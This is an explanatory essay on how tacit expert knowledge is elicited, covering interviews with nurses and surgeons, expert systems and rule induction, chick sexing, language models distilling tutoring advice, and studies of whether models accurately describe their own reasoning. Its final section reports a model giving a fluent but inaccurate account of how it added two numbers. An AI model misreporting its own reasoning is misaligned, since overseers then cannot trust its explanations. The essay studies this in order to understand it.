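The nurse might answer the second probe by saying that this baby had digested every feed that week. The interviewer would then know that the nurse was responding to a change in this baby, not to an amount of undigested milk that would be worrying in any baby. If asked a general question about the signs of illness, the nurse would probably have said only "undigested milk".

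The question about a new nurse is useful because experts take much of what they do for granted. Hoffman's probes include asking the expert about a time they noticed something others missed, and then asking "Were you right?" The second question is easy to forget, but without it the interviewer may collect cues the expert is proud of that lead to wrong predictions.

### What the neonatal nurses knew

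In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and K. Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who cared for newborns in intensive care. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but when asked how, they at first could not describe it. The researchers then asked about particular babies and, as Kahneman and Klein relate, identified a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and wrote a training programme for new nurses.

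The nurses had evidently paid attention to at least some of the cues, which, according to Ericsson and Simon, makes later recall possible. But an interviewer could easily have concluded from their first answer that they couldn't put their knowledge into words, like a typist who can find a key but can't say where it is.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same method to study a different illness, necrotizing enterocolitis. This is a bowel infection in which part of the bowel dies, and it kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. The early signs are hard to interpret because any baby in intensive care is likely to show them at some point. Militello's team interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and 5 less experienced ones at three hospitals, for an hour and a half to two hours each. They asked every nurse for a case in which she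 had rightly suspected the illness, then for one in which she had wrongly suspected it, and finally for one she had missed.

The researchers divided the transcripts into 117 stages, starting a new one whenever the nurse's view of the situation changed, and recorded the cues and the level of concern at each. The textbooks they consulted often gave a single list of signs without separating early from late ones, and mostly concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses' accounts were closer to a procedure. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling abdomen, made a nurse look for more. If two or more occurred together with signs of infection, such as a change of colour or activity, she usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant the baby needed immediate attention. The nurses also judged each sign against the individual baby's history.

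Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses, and suggested that two years of nursing may be enough to learn these strategies. Or the interviews may have mainly brought out what everyone on the ward knew. That knowledge would still help a newcomer, since it was missing from the books. But an analyst who wants to know what makes the best nurses better has to interview real beginners for comparison.

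### How much experts leave out

The nurses knew they could not explain themselves, but experts who describe a procedure fluently may also leave out much of it. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports that research in various fields suggests experts often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions. Surgical training depends heavily on experts' descriptions of procedures.

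In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Clark and several of the same colleagues measured the omissions. They filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. They also used cognitive task analysis with three other surgeons to draw up a list of 46 steps, and compared it with transcripts of the lessons. On average, the teachers omitted 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions, or 60% of the list. They explained *how* to perform only 13% of the actions.

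The researchers then interviewed the three teachers. Before any prompting, these surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%). With probes, the average rose to 31 (66%), so an interview with one expert still left out a third of the steps on average.

Three surgeons is a very small sample, and the scoring may exaggerate the omissions. The researchers compared transcripts, so a teacher who silently demonstrated a step would probably have got no credit for it. The list also came from the same kind of interview the researchers were testing, so it probably favours the kind of detail such interviews produce. Some "omitted" steps may belong to another surgeon's way of operating. Still, these problems matter less for the comparison between 44% and 66%, because both figures come from what the same people said in the same interview.

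How many experts an analyst needs depends on whether they omit the same steps. Suppose each expert reports a proportion *p* of the steps, and their omissions are independent. Then *n* experts together will report

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.66, two experts would cover 88% of the steps and three would cover 96%. Three experts without prompting (*p* = 0.44) would cover 82%. But surgeons with similar training have probably made many of the same steps automatic, and if they all omitted exactly the same ones, the total would stay at 66% however many were interviewed. The true figure should lie between the two. Three experts are therefore a reasonable start, and the analyst can stop when another interview produces hardly any new steps.

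Training based on these methods seems to work well. In 2013 Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, that compared such training with training whose content came from other sources. The average advantage was about 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner trained with these methods would do better than about 81% of the other learners. However, the benefit varied a great deal with the method and the setting, and there were not many studies. Courses based on cognitive task analysis may also be better partly because someone spent more time preparing them.

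### How the interviews go wrong

An expert who knows how a case ended may make it sound neater than it was. A nurse who remembers that the baby was infected will easily recall the pale skin and may forget the normal temperature that reassured her at the time. It helps to ask about false alarms and missed cases, as Militello did, because a sign that was just as prominent in the false alarms is a poor guide. The interviewer can also go through the case in order and ask what the nurse knew at 2 a.m., before the later events.

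Recordings and simulations make it easier to establish what happened. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) describes interviews in which nine specialists watched video clips of heart bypass operations to prompt their recall. Militello, Salwei and colleagues (2023) interviewed 102 anaesthesiologists after simulated emergencies, so the researchers could know exactly what had happened in each case. But a video shows only what happened in the room, so the expert still has to remember or infer what they were thinking.

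A probe can also suggest an answer to the expert. Klein's team expected fire commanders to compare two options, but found that they usually thought of only one. The commanders imagined carrying it out, and changed it or tried another only if they foresaw a problem. If the interviewers had asked "Which two options were you comparing?", some commanders might have supplied a second option they hadn't considered at the time. Even Hoffman's published list has a leading question, "Did you make a spatial picture in your head?"

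Experts often disagree, and the analyst then has to decide what to write down. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues combined interviews about adult sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) with a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. This suited their purpose, which was to agree on a course for nursing students. It is less suitable for finding out how experts think, because an unusual cue that only one nurse has learned to notice may disappear from the final version. An analyst can avoid this by recording who reported each cue and in which case. Recording the case also helps because two experts who seem to disagree may see different kinds of patient.

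Once the analyst has combined the interviews, the experts should review the result and correct it. They are good at spotting false statements, but they may fill a gap from their own knowledge without noticing it. Novices should review it too, because a novice who tries to follow the description will get stuck at the gap. The plan for Crandall's nursing project, recorded in the grants database Grantome, was to have both highly experienced and novice nurses evaluate the resulting profile of nurses' decisions.

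These methods take a lot of time. Militello's 19 interviews took around 30 hours, not counting transcription and coding. Training the interviewers also takes time, and in the large study of anaesthesiologists it was difficult to get them all to work in the same way. Militello (2026) reviews a simplified set of methods, first published in 1998, for people who have not studied psychology. There is also no settled standard for judging the work. At a 2014 panel called *How to tell a "Good" Cognitive Task Analysis?* (Bisantz, Endsley and colleagues), several of the field's leading figures, including Klein, Hoffman and Militello, noted that little guidance on best practice was available.

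### Whether the analyst invents the cues

Even if these interviews produce useful lists of cues, the experts may not use those cues. People readily invent reasons for choices they never made, as in the experiment with the switched photographs. If a nurse says she just knew, and a researcher hoping for cues then questions her for two hours, she is under some pressure to come up with a few. The researcher also decides which of her remarks count as cues.

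Kahneman and Klein accept part of this objection. Citing Nisbett and Wilson, they write that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately. On their view, the interviews "provide a basis for making inferences" about how people decide, so the analyst should treat a reported cue as a hypothesis even if the nurse is sure of it.

Some of the usual replies to the sceptic are weak. In Militello's study, two people independently coded a sample of 24 stages and agreed well about which cues the nurses had mentioned (0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that the researchers did not read the cues into the transcripts at random, but the nurses could still have been wrong about themselves. Confirmation by nurses at a second hospital is also weak evidence, because nurses everywhere may share the same mistaken theory. Better results from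 training show that the content is worth teaching, but that could be true even if experts work in some other way.

The cues that contradicted adult medicine are much harder to dismiss. If the nurses had been constructing plausible reasons from general medical knowledge, they should have named the standard signs of infection. Instead they named some signs that the literature lacked and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. They most likely learned these from babies, directly or through colleagues. But this reasoning applies only to the unexpected cues. When a nurse mentions a textbook sign, the interviewer cannot tell whether she used it that night or remembered it from the textbook.

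Even a sign that a nurse really used may not distinguish sick babies from healthy ones. Interviews about memorable cases can't show whether it does, so someone would have to check the records of many babies, including those who showed the sign and stayed well.

### Language models as interviewers

Much of the cost of these interviews is skilled labour, and a language model might be able to do some of that work. A model could question hundreds of experts with the same probes, which even the trained interviewers in the anaesthesiology study found difficult. Unlike a questionnaire, it could also follow up on unexpected answers.

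In *Expert Mind*, Cervera (2026) proposes a system for preserving the knowledge of engineers and technicians in the energy industry before they retire. Experts would give recorded interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, based on cognitive task analysis, and think aloud while working on real or simulated problems. A language model would extract facts, rules of thumb, warning signs and lessons from the transcripts. The experts would check these before the system stored them, and the model would then answer colleagues' questions. Cervera does not describe the model as conducting the interviews.

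Cervera reports no results but predicts, based on comparable systems, that 78% to 85% of the system's factual claims will be accurate at first and more than 85% later. These targets concern only whether the answers match what the expert knows, so a system could reach them while missing most of the expert's skill. A better test, suggested by the surgeons' study, would be to assign experts at random to a human or a model interviewer and count how many steps on an independently prepared list each interviewer recovers. Researchers should also count the false steps, since a persistent interviewer could recover more of the listed steps by encouraging guesses.

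The proposed system would give each item a confidence score based on how many sources support it. A rule that only one person knows, like the forecaster's way of timing the fog, would presumably score low, although such rules are the main reason for interviewing that person. If a model asks the questions, its training on published text may also lead it to steer a nurse towards the published signs of infection. Keeping the full transcript would at least let a reader see whether the nurse or the model mentioned a cue first.

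*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) replaces interviews with language models that infer tacit knowledge from experts' decisions, because existing methods are hard to extend to many experts.

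## How to learn from what experts do instead of what they say

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to problems in a narrow field. An expert system has a knowledge base of rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, conclude this", and an inference engine that selects the rules that apply to a case. The engineers got most of the rules by interviewing specialists.

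### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests. Engineers at Stanford University worked through 100 patients' cases with a lung specialist and wrote 55 rules, none of which appeared in a textbook. When they ran the rules on more cases, the program sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis that followed logically from what the specialist had told them, which surprised and frustrated him. They corrected the rules and tested them on 150 new cases. The program agreed with the specialist in roughly 90% to 100% of these, depending on the disease and on how close a match they required. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time.

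Feigenbaum concluded that much of experts' knowledge stays private because they are unable, rather than unwilling, to share it. He thought a patient questioner could still uncover it by working through many specific problems with them. Cognitive task analysis is based on the same principle.

PUFF was a favourable case because instruments had already reduced each patient to a short list of numbers. In many other fields the interviews were slow, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, credits Feigenbaum with identifying it. Michie thought that no more than ten expert systems were then making money. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, blamed the field's flamboyant name for some of the unrealistic expectations. Hubert Dreyfus argued more broadly in *What Artificial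 Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992) that rules cannot capture everyday understanding or produce a system as good as an expert. PUFF's results suggest that this claim is too strong for narrow tasks with good measurements.

Michie concluded from his laboratory's tests that the more complex a skill is, the smaller the share of it experts can state. If so, longer interviews would not be enough. But he noticed that experts usually train an apprentice by going through a carefully ordered series of examples rather than reciting rules, and he thought a computer could learn the same way.

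### Rules from soybean cases

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published a comparison of the two approaches, reprinted in 1999 as *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*. They got one set of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from plant pathologists. A computer program derived the other from several hundred diagnosed cases, a process called induction. In outline, the program worked as follows:

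1. It took one case of a disease, such as purple seed stain.
2. It removed or loosened conditions in the description of that case, to make it as general as possible without fitting a case of any other disease.
3. It set aside all the cases of purple seed stain that the new description fitted, and started again with one of those left over.
4. It joined the resulting descriptions with "or" to make a rule.

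The pathologists' rules had a different form, because pathologists consider some symptoms more important than others. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), explain how they turned such statements into a score:

evidence = 0.8 × (share of main signs present) + 0.2 × (share of supporting signs present)

For powdery mildew, the main signs are abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper surface of the leaf, and a date in August or September. The supporting signs are low rainfall and a temperature that is at least normal. A plant with all three main signs and one supporting sign scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. If the mildew is on the underside of the leaf instead, the score falls to about 0.63, below the minimum of 0.65, so the program rules out powdery mildew.

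Michalski and colleagues give these results for 340 cases:

| | Pathologists' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules almost always put the right disease on a short list but often failed to put it first. So the pathologists had explained what each disease looks like, but not how to choose between two that look alike. The scoring may have caused some of these failures, since the researchers chose the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 themselves.

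Michie gives different figures, from a run in 1976. The rules of Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, got 83% of 376 new cases right, and the computer's induced rules got all but one right. Jacobsen then worked hard on his rules and raised their accuracy to 93%, so he could state more than his first attempt suggested. He eventually adopted the computer's rules for his own reference.

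The program still depended on what experts had told the researchers. Somebody had to choose which features of a plant to record, and Michie knew of no source for that choice except a specialist. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, add that the program used some of the experts' knowledge about the diseases. The soybean study therefore compared the experts' stated rules with a program that used both expert advice and examples.

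Ben-David and Mandel tested how well a model could learn people's judgments from examples alone. They asked business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers based on four qualities, such as teaching method, and then to write if–then rules that would reproduce their grades. Only 14 students completed both parts to their own satisfaction. The researchers trained a small neural network on 70% of each student's grades and used it to predict the rest. For all 14 students, the network predicted the grades better than the student's own rules did. Its average squared error was 0.319, compared with 1.269 for the rules.

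The students were not experts and wrote only one draft. The if–then format may also have hurt their results. Four qualities with five levels each make 625 possible lecturers, and each student wrote only about 13 rules to cover them. A weighted sum of the four qualities had an average error of 0.533, less than half that of the rules. People choosing between homes could say fairly accurately how much each feature mattered to them, so these students might have done better if asked for weights.

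### How to tell male chicks from female ones

Hatcheries that produce egg-laying hens want to stop feeding the males as soon as possible, but day-old chicks of both sexes look almost the same. Professional chick sexers examine a tiny bump, called the bead, inside the chick's rear opening. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy and look at each one for about half a second. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

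In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) found that they could teach much of the visual part of the skill in about a minute. Biederman had looked at published photographs of the chicks' genitals on and off for almost twenty years without seeing what distinguished the sexes. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important area in each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that these were what mattered.

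The researchers asked 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing to judge the sex of the chicks in 18 of the photographs, shown in random order. About half then read a page of instructions that told them to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. A round shape, like a ball or a watermelon, meant a male, and a shape that was flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree meant a female. Everyone then judged the photographs again.

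| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | – |

This does not mean the novices had become better than professionals. The photographs mostly showed rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape more clearly. The novices also hadn't learned to hold a chick and expose the bead without injuring the bird.

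The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the instructions described what professionals do. Before reading them, the novices had trouble with different photographs than the professionals did (a correlation of 0.21). Afterwards, they had trouble with mostly the same ones (0.82). Flaws in the photographs may have contributed to the higher correlation. In one picture of a female, the camera angle made a concave bead look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong, though the angle would mislead only someone judging by shape.

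The study shows that a skill can stay tacit for decades even though it can be put into words. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but that was little use to anyone who didn't know where to look. Biederman could describe shapes but needed an expert to point out which one mattered. The training probably also helped to keep the skill tacit. Trainees sorted live chicks while an expert checked their work, and none of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram. When an expert says that nobody could explain a skill, a questioner should take this as a report of how people have learned it so far.

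A minute's instruction doesn't replace full training, though. The professionals said it took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and years more to learn the rare types. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for every chick sexed correctly and deducted 35 cents for every mistake. At 95% accuracy, a sexer who sorted 1,000 chicks would have earned $9.50 and lost $17.50. To make any money, a sexer had to be right more than 97.2% of the time.

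### Polanyi's paradox

In 2014 the economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell to explain which jobs computers had replaced. To automate a task with ordinary software, a programmer must be able to write down every step, and people cannot do that for many of the things they find easy. Autor called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. Because of it, computers had taken over routine work with clear rules, such as bookkeeping, but not work that depends on persuasion and judgement, or work such as cleaning that depends on adapting to physical surroundings. Many of the routine jobs were in the middle of the pay scale, so the share of jobs at the top and bottom grew.

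Learning from examples avoids the obstacle because nobody has to write down the steps. To build a program that recognises faces, engineers collect many photographs labelled with people's names. A training procedure then adjusts the weights of a neural network until its answers match the labels. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program trained partly on records of people playing the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

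As of 2026, this approach has worked for many of the standard examples of tacit knowledge. Computers can recognise faces, write persuasive paragraphs and drive taxis through city traffic without a human driver. Manual work in cluttered and unfamiliar places has been harder to automate, probably in part because people leave far fewer records of how they clean a kitchen than of how they write.

A computer that learns a skill this way does not make the knowledge explicit, since its developers can't explain the skill either, and it may not use the expert's method at all. This hardly matters to a company that only wants the work done, but a teacher still needs an explanation in words. Language models may be able to provide one, because they can describe the patterns they find in examples.

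### Guidance from tutoring conversations

Mina Cho, Russell Funk, Alok Gupta and Mochen Yang tested this idea in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used an existing collection of 700 online conversations between mathematics tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Expert teachers had written what they would have said instead. In one excerpt, a child answered that someone who has four cookies and eats three has ten left. The novice wrote "That was a good try" and awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

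The researchers who collected the conversations had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and summarised the tutors' thinking in three steps. The tutor works out what kind of error the child has made, chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind that strategy. Each step comes with a list of options, such as "Provide a hint".

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It produced a list of eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort and asking questions that lead the child to the mistake. For comparison, they also had the model write one set of guidance without the conversations, and another from the conversations in exactly three steps.

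They tested all the guidance with both GPT-4o and people. GPT-4o used it to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. For each type of guidance, they also recruited 100 people without experience of tutoring mathematics, plus another 100 who received no guidance. After excluding those who failed an attention check or ignored the instructions, they had 456 people, who each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded. The table gives the average results in points.

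| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in any form | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The best guidance came from conversations, with no limit on the number of steps. Compared with the framework from the interviews, it improved the model's replies by 0.246 points and narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points. Novices who received it scored about the same as experts, though this estimate is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.784 to 0.607).

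GPT-4o wrote the guidance and also scored the replies. To check its scores, Cho and colleagues had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 replies. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's scores was 0.71 overall and 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness. Scoring the replies with Grok, a model from another company, gave similar results. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4o just preferred its own style, but nobody measured whether children learned more from the replies.

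The gain was also clearest in tone. Novices who had the guidance from conversations scored 0.818 points higher for caring than those who had the interview framework, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's replies showed the same pattern. The first step in the guidance is to acknowledge the child's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies opened with a phrase such as "Good try". Encouraging the student is only one of about ten possible strategies in the interview framework.

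This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that experts failed to articulate what they know. The interview framework lists many good strategies but not which one a novice should use. It could be rewritten as eight plain instructions, with encouragement near the top, without any new knowledge of the experts. Being kind to a child who makes a mistake is also hardly tacit knowledge. Cho and colleagues also tried general advice on correcting students from two university websites. With this advice, the model's replies scored about as well overall as with the guidance from conversations, but 0.404 and 0.603 points lower on usefulness. So GPT-4o may have learned something specific about mathematics tutoring from the conversations, even though most of their advantage over the interviews came from something else.

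It is also uncertain how much of the guidance came from the experts' behaviour. GPT-4o wrote clearly better guidance when it was given the conversations. But when the researchers repeated the experiment on the model's replies with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guidance written without the conversations did about as well. These models' training may already have covered how good tutors respond. With an older, weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the interview framework produced better replies than any of the guidance the model wrote itself.

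The study does show that a model can turn a few hundred records into advice at least as helpful as a framework from expert interviews, at very little cost. But as with training based on interviews, the advice can be good without describing how the experts think.

### What behaviour leaves out

Records may miss rare situations. A mistake that children make once in a thousand conversations has only a 27% chance of appearing in a record of 320, and raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000. An interviewer can ask for the strangest case the expert remembers. Interviews therefore complement records, since people remember unusual cases and forget the routine ones that fill a record. For chick sexing, Biederman and Shiffrar suggested collecting pictures of the rare types in an album, so that trainees would not have to wait years to see them all.

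A record also shows what an expert did but not why. When chick sexers could not tell the sex of a chick, they sometimes called it male to hide a possible mistake, presumably because nobody checked the discarded males. Someone who studied only their decisions might conclude that an ambiguous bead is a sign of a male. The induced rule for purple seed stain has a similar problem. One of its two alternatives requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no mention of discoloured seeds. It may have worked on the cases in the study, but a pathologist would hardly give it as a reason for the diagnosis, and it might fail if a new disease also damaged the seeds. Bloomfield, a critic of rule induction, objected that experts still have to explain why a feature is relevant, which takes the time the method was supposed to save.

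Experts' decisions can also be wrong, and a program that learns from them will learn their mistakes. One remedy is to train the program on outcomes instead. Michie describes a student who built a program to forecast the Dow Jones share index. The student trained one version on a professional forecaster's past predictions and another on the index's past movements. Michie expected the second approach to work better in general. But that version learns about the stock market, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the forecaster thinks.

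The record itself can contain errors. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) relays a note by Marion Edwards, who had found contradictions in a public version of the soybean data. For one leaf disease, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. The public data matched the induced rule, but another file from Michalski matched the pathologists' rule, and Edwards could not determine which was right. If the original cases had the wrong rainfall, the program learned the error, and testing it on other cases from the same source would not have revealed this.

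Finally, the record may lack a cue that the expert uses. The forecaster who timed the fog by counting the visible floors of a building would have left a record of her forecasts and the weather, but not of the view from her window. A written tutoring conversation does not show how long a child hesitated. In more than half of the 280 conversations that Cho and colleagues set aside for testing, the excerpt did not even make clear what problem the child was trying to solve.

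A questioner can look for missing cues by asking the expert to do the task from the record alone. When professional chick sexers judged photographs, their estimated accuracy was only about 84%, even after the researchers adjusted for how common each type of chick is. Their usual accuracy is 98% or more. In their usual work, they evidently used a cue that the photographs did not show, and Biederman and Shiffrar guessed that it was how the bead changes shape under the sexer's thumb.

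## How to treat a language model's account of its own reasoning

GPT-4o was describing other people's skill when it turned tutoring conversations into advice. Language models will also describe how they did something themselves, and researchers can sometimes compare that explanation with the model's activations, the numbers it computed while producing the answer.

### How Claude added two numbers

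In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published an example involving Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released the previous October. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that it had actually used two paths at once:

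1. One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a total near 92.
2. The other path finds only the last digit. It registers that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and looks up the last digit of their sum, which is 5.
3. Together the two results settle the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The second path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do. But no step in either path carries a 1.

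To trace the paths, the researchers built a substitute for part of the network. It approximately reproduces Claude's activations using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise. They ran every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, plotted when each feature was active, and identified one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They then drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer.

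Since the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested such findings by altering features in Claude itself. One test of the 6-and-9 feature used a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which doesn't look like arithmetic. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959 and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one that responds to two 9s, the model predicted 1998.

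Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples they published are ones where the method worked. The addition case therefore shows that a model can give a seemingly sincere but wrong explanation of its own reasoning, but not how often this happens.

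### Why a model can add one way and explain another

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating its training text, where people routinely carry the 1, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever weights led to right answers. Ordinary training doesn't check for such a mismatch, and the reply about carrying would probably score well because the arithmetic is correct.

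This resembles the two-loop theory of typing, in which the process that answers questions never receives the details of how the fingers found the keys. In both cases a performer can be fast and accurate at something it describes badly. But there are differences:

- Typists left some keys blank, so a questioner could see that their knowledge had gaps. Claude's answer was fluent and complete. In this respect it is more like the ball players who described the path of the ball when asked about the angle of their gaze.
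- A typist can watch a finger and report where it went. The answer "95" contains no trace of how the model calculated it.
- Nobody has shown that Claude has two separate loops. The same network adds and explains, and its design lets it draw on activations from earlier in a conversation when it writes later words. The information is therefore within reach, even if the model makes no use of it.

Researchers have since studied addition in other models. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from 2026, describes how Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, represents a number as positions on several circles. Each circle works like a clock face and records the remainder after dividing by a particular value. On the circles for 2, 5 and 10, the number 17 sits at 1, 2 and 7. To add 6 and 8, the model adds their positions on each circle separately and gets 0, 4 and 4, which match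 14. It uses the same mechanism for calendar questions. Asked what month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February.

The researchers altered these circles and saw the predicted month change, which confirmed that the circles affect the answer. They call their account incomplete because they had to make the circles many times larger than normal. Earlier work had found number circles in several other models, including the older GPT-J. Claude's last-digit path also calculates the remainder after dividing by 10, so the models may have more in common than the two descriptions suggest. A person would be unlikely to give either method as an explanation.

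### How to test for privileged access

Anyone who learned addition at school could have predicted Claude's reply about carrying the 1 without knowing anything about Claude. A model's account shows privileged access only if it is more accurate than what an outsider, such as another model, could say from the same inputs and behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson made the same comparison between participants and observers.

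Felix Binder and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2024 with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3. They trained each model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second letter, without giving the answer. They also trained other models to make the same predictions from records of that model's behaviour. Each model predicted the properties of its own answers better than the others could.

This is evidence of privileged access, but of a limited kind. A model could succeed by computing its answer internally and reporting the second letter, much as people can name the last word of a song by running through it in their heads. It could do this without any access to *how* it produces the answer.

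In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) that had no special training in self-prediction. They measured which sentence in a pair each model assigned a higher probability, which can be read directly from the model's calculations, and also asked the model which sentence was grammatical. If models use their own probabilities when they answer, a model's stated judgements should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. The researchers found no evidence of this closer match.

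The two results are compatible, since one set of models was trained on the task and the other was not. It may also matter that a model can answer a question about grammar from what people have written about grammar, without knowing anything about itself, just as Claude could answer from what people have written about sums.

### Planting a concept in the activations

A more direct test is to change something inside a model and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a technique called concept injection:

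1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtract its average activations for other words. What remains represents the concept of dust.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its mind, and ask whether it detects one.
3. While it answers, add the dust pattern to its activations. In control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model says coherently that it detects a thought, names the right concept, and reports the detection *before* it mentions the word.

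Without the last condition, a model could find itself writing about dust and conclude that someone had planted the idea.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best place, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials it never claimed to detect a thought. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and only Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1. The newest dates from August 2025, and Anthropic has released more capable models since, so the 20% figure may be out of date.

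At low strengths, the model usually failed to detect the concept. At high strengths, the concept dominated its response, and with "dust" the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one. In one trial with "ocean", it said it detected no thought, then added that the ocean remained calm.

To test whether an injection makes a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose right answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. But its ability to notice an injected concept depended on Lindsey explaining the experiment first. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that Opus 4.1 had noticed the concept.

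Even a successful report can contain invented details. When Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly said it detected something related to loudness or shouting. It also described the thought as "overly intense". Nobody can check that description, and the wording of the question may have prompted it.

### Whether this is self-knowledge

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel look at two kinds of evidence and argue that the results of such experiments have simpler explanations.

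In the first kind, a model is given sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to predict the labels of new sentences. Li Ji-An and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 8B could do this. But the labels also followed the meaning of the sentences, for instance whether someone had done something wrong, so the model could have predicted them from the text alone. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input, and these matched or beat the model. When they used labels that no longer followed the meaning, the model did little better than always picking the more common label would.

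They got a similar result for a 2026 study of conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and a statement in its prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of France". The labels recorded how strongly the activations favoured each side. For one set of labels, Llama 3 70B predicted 46% correctly and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers given only two names, like "France" and "Rome", got 50% and 57%.

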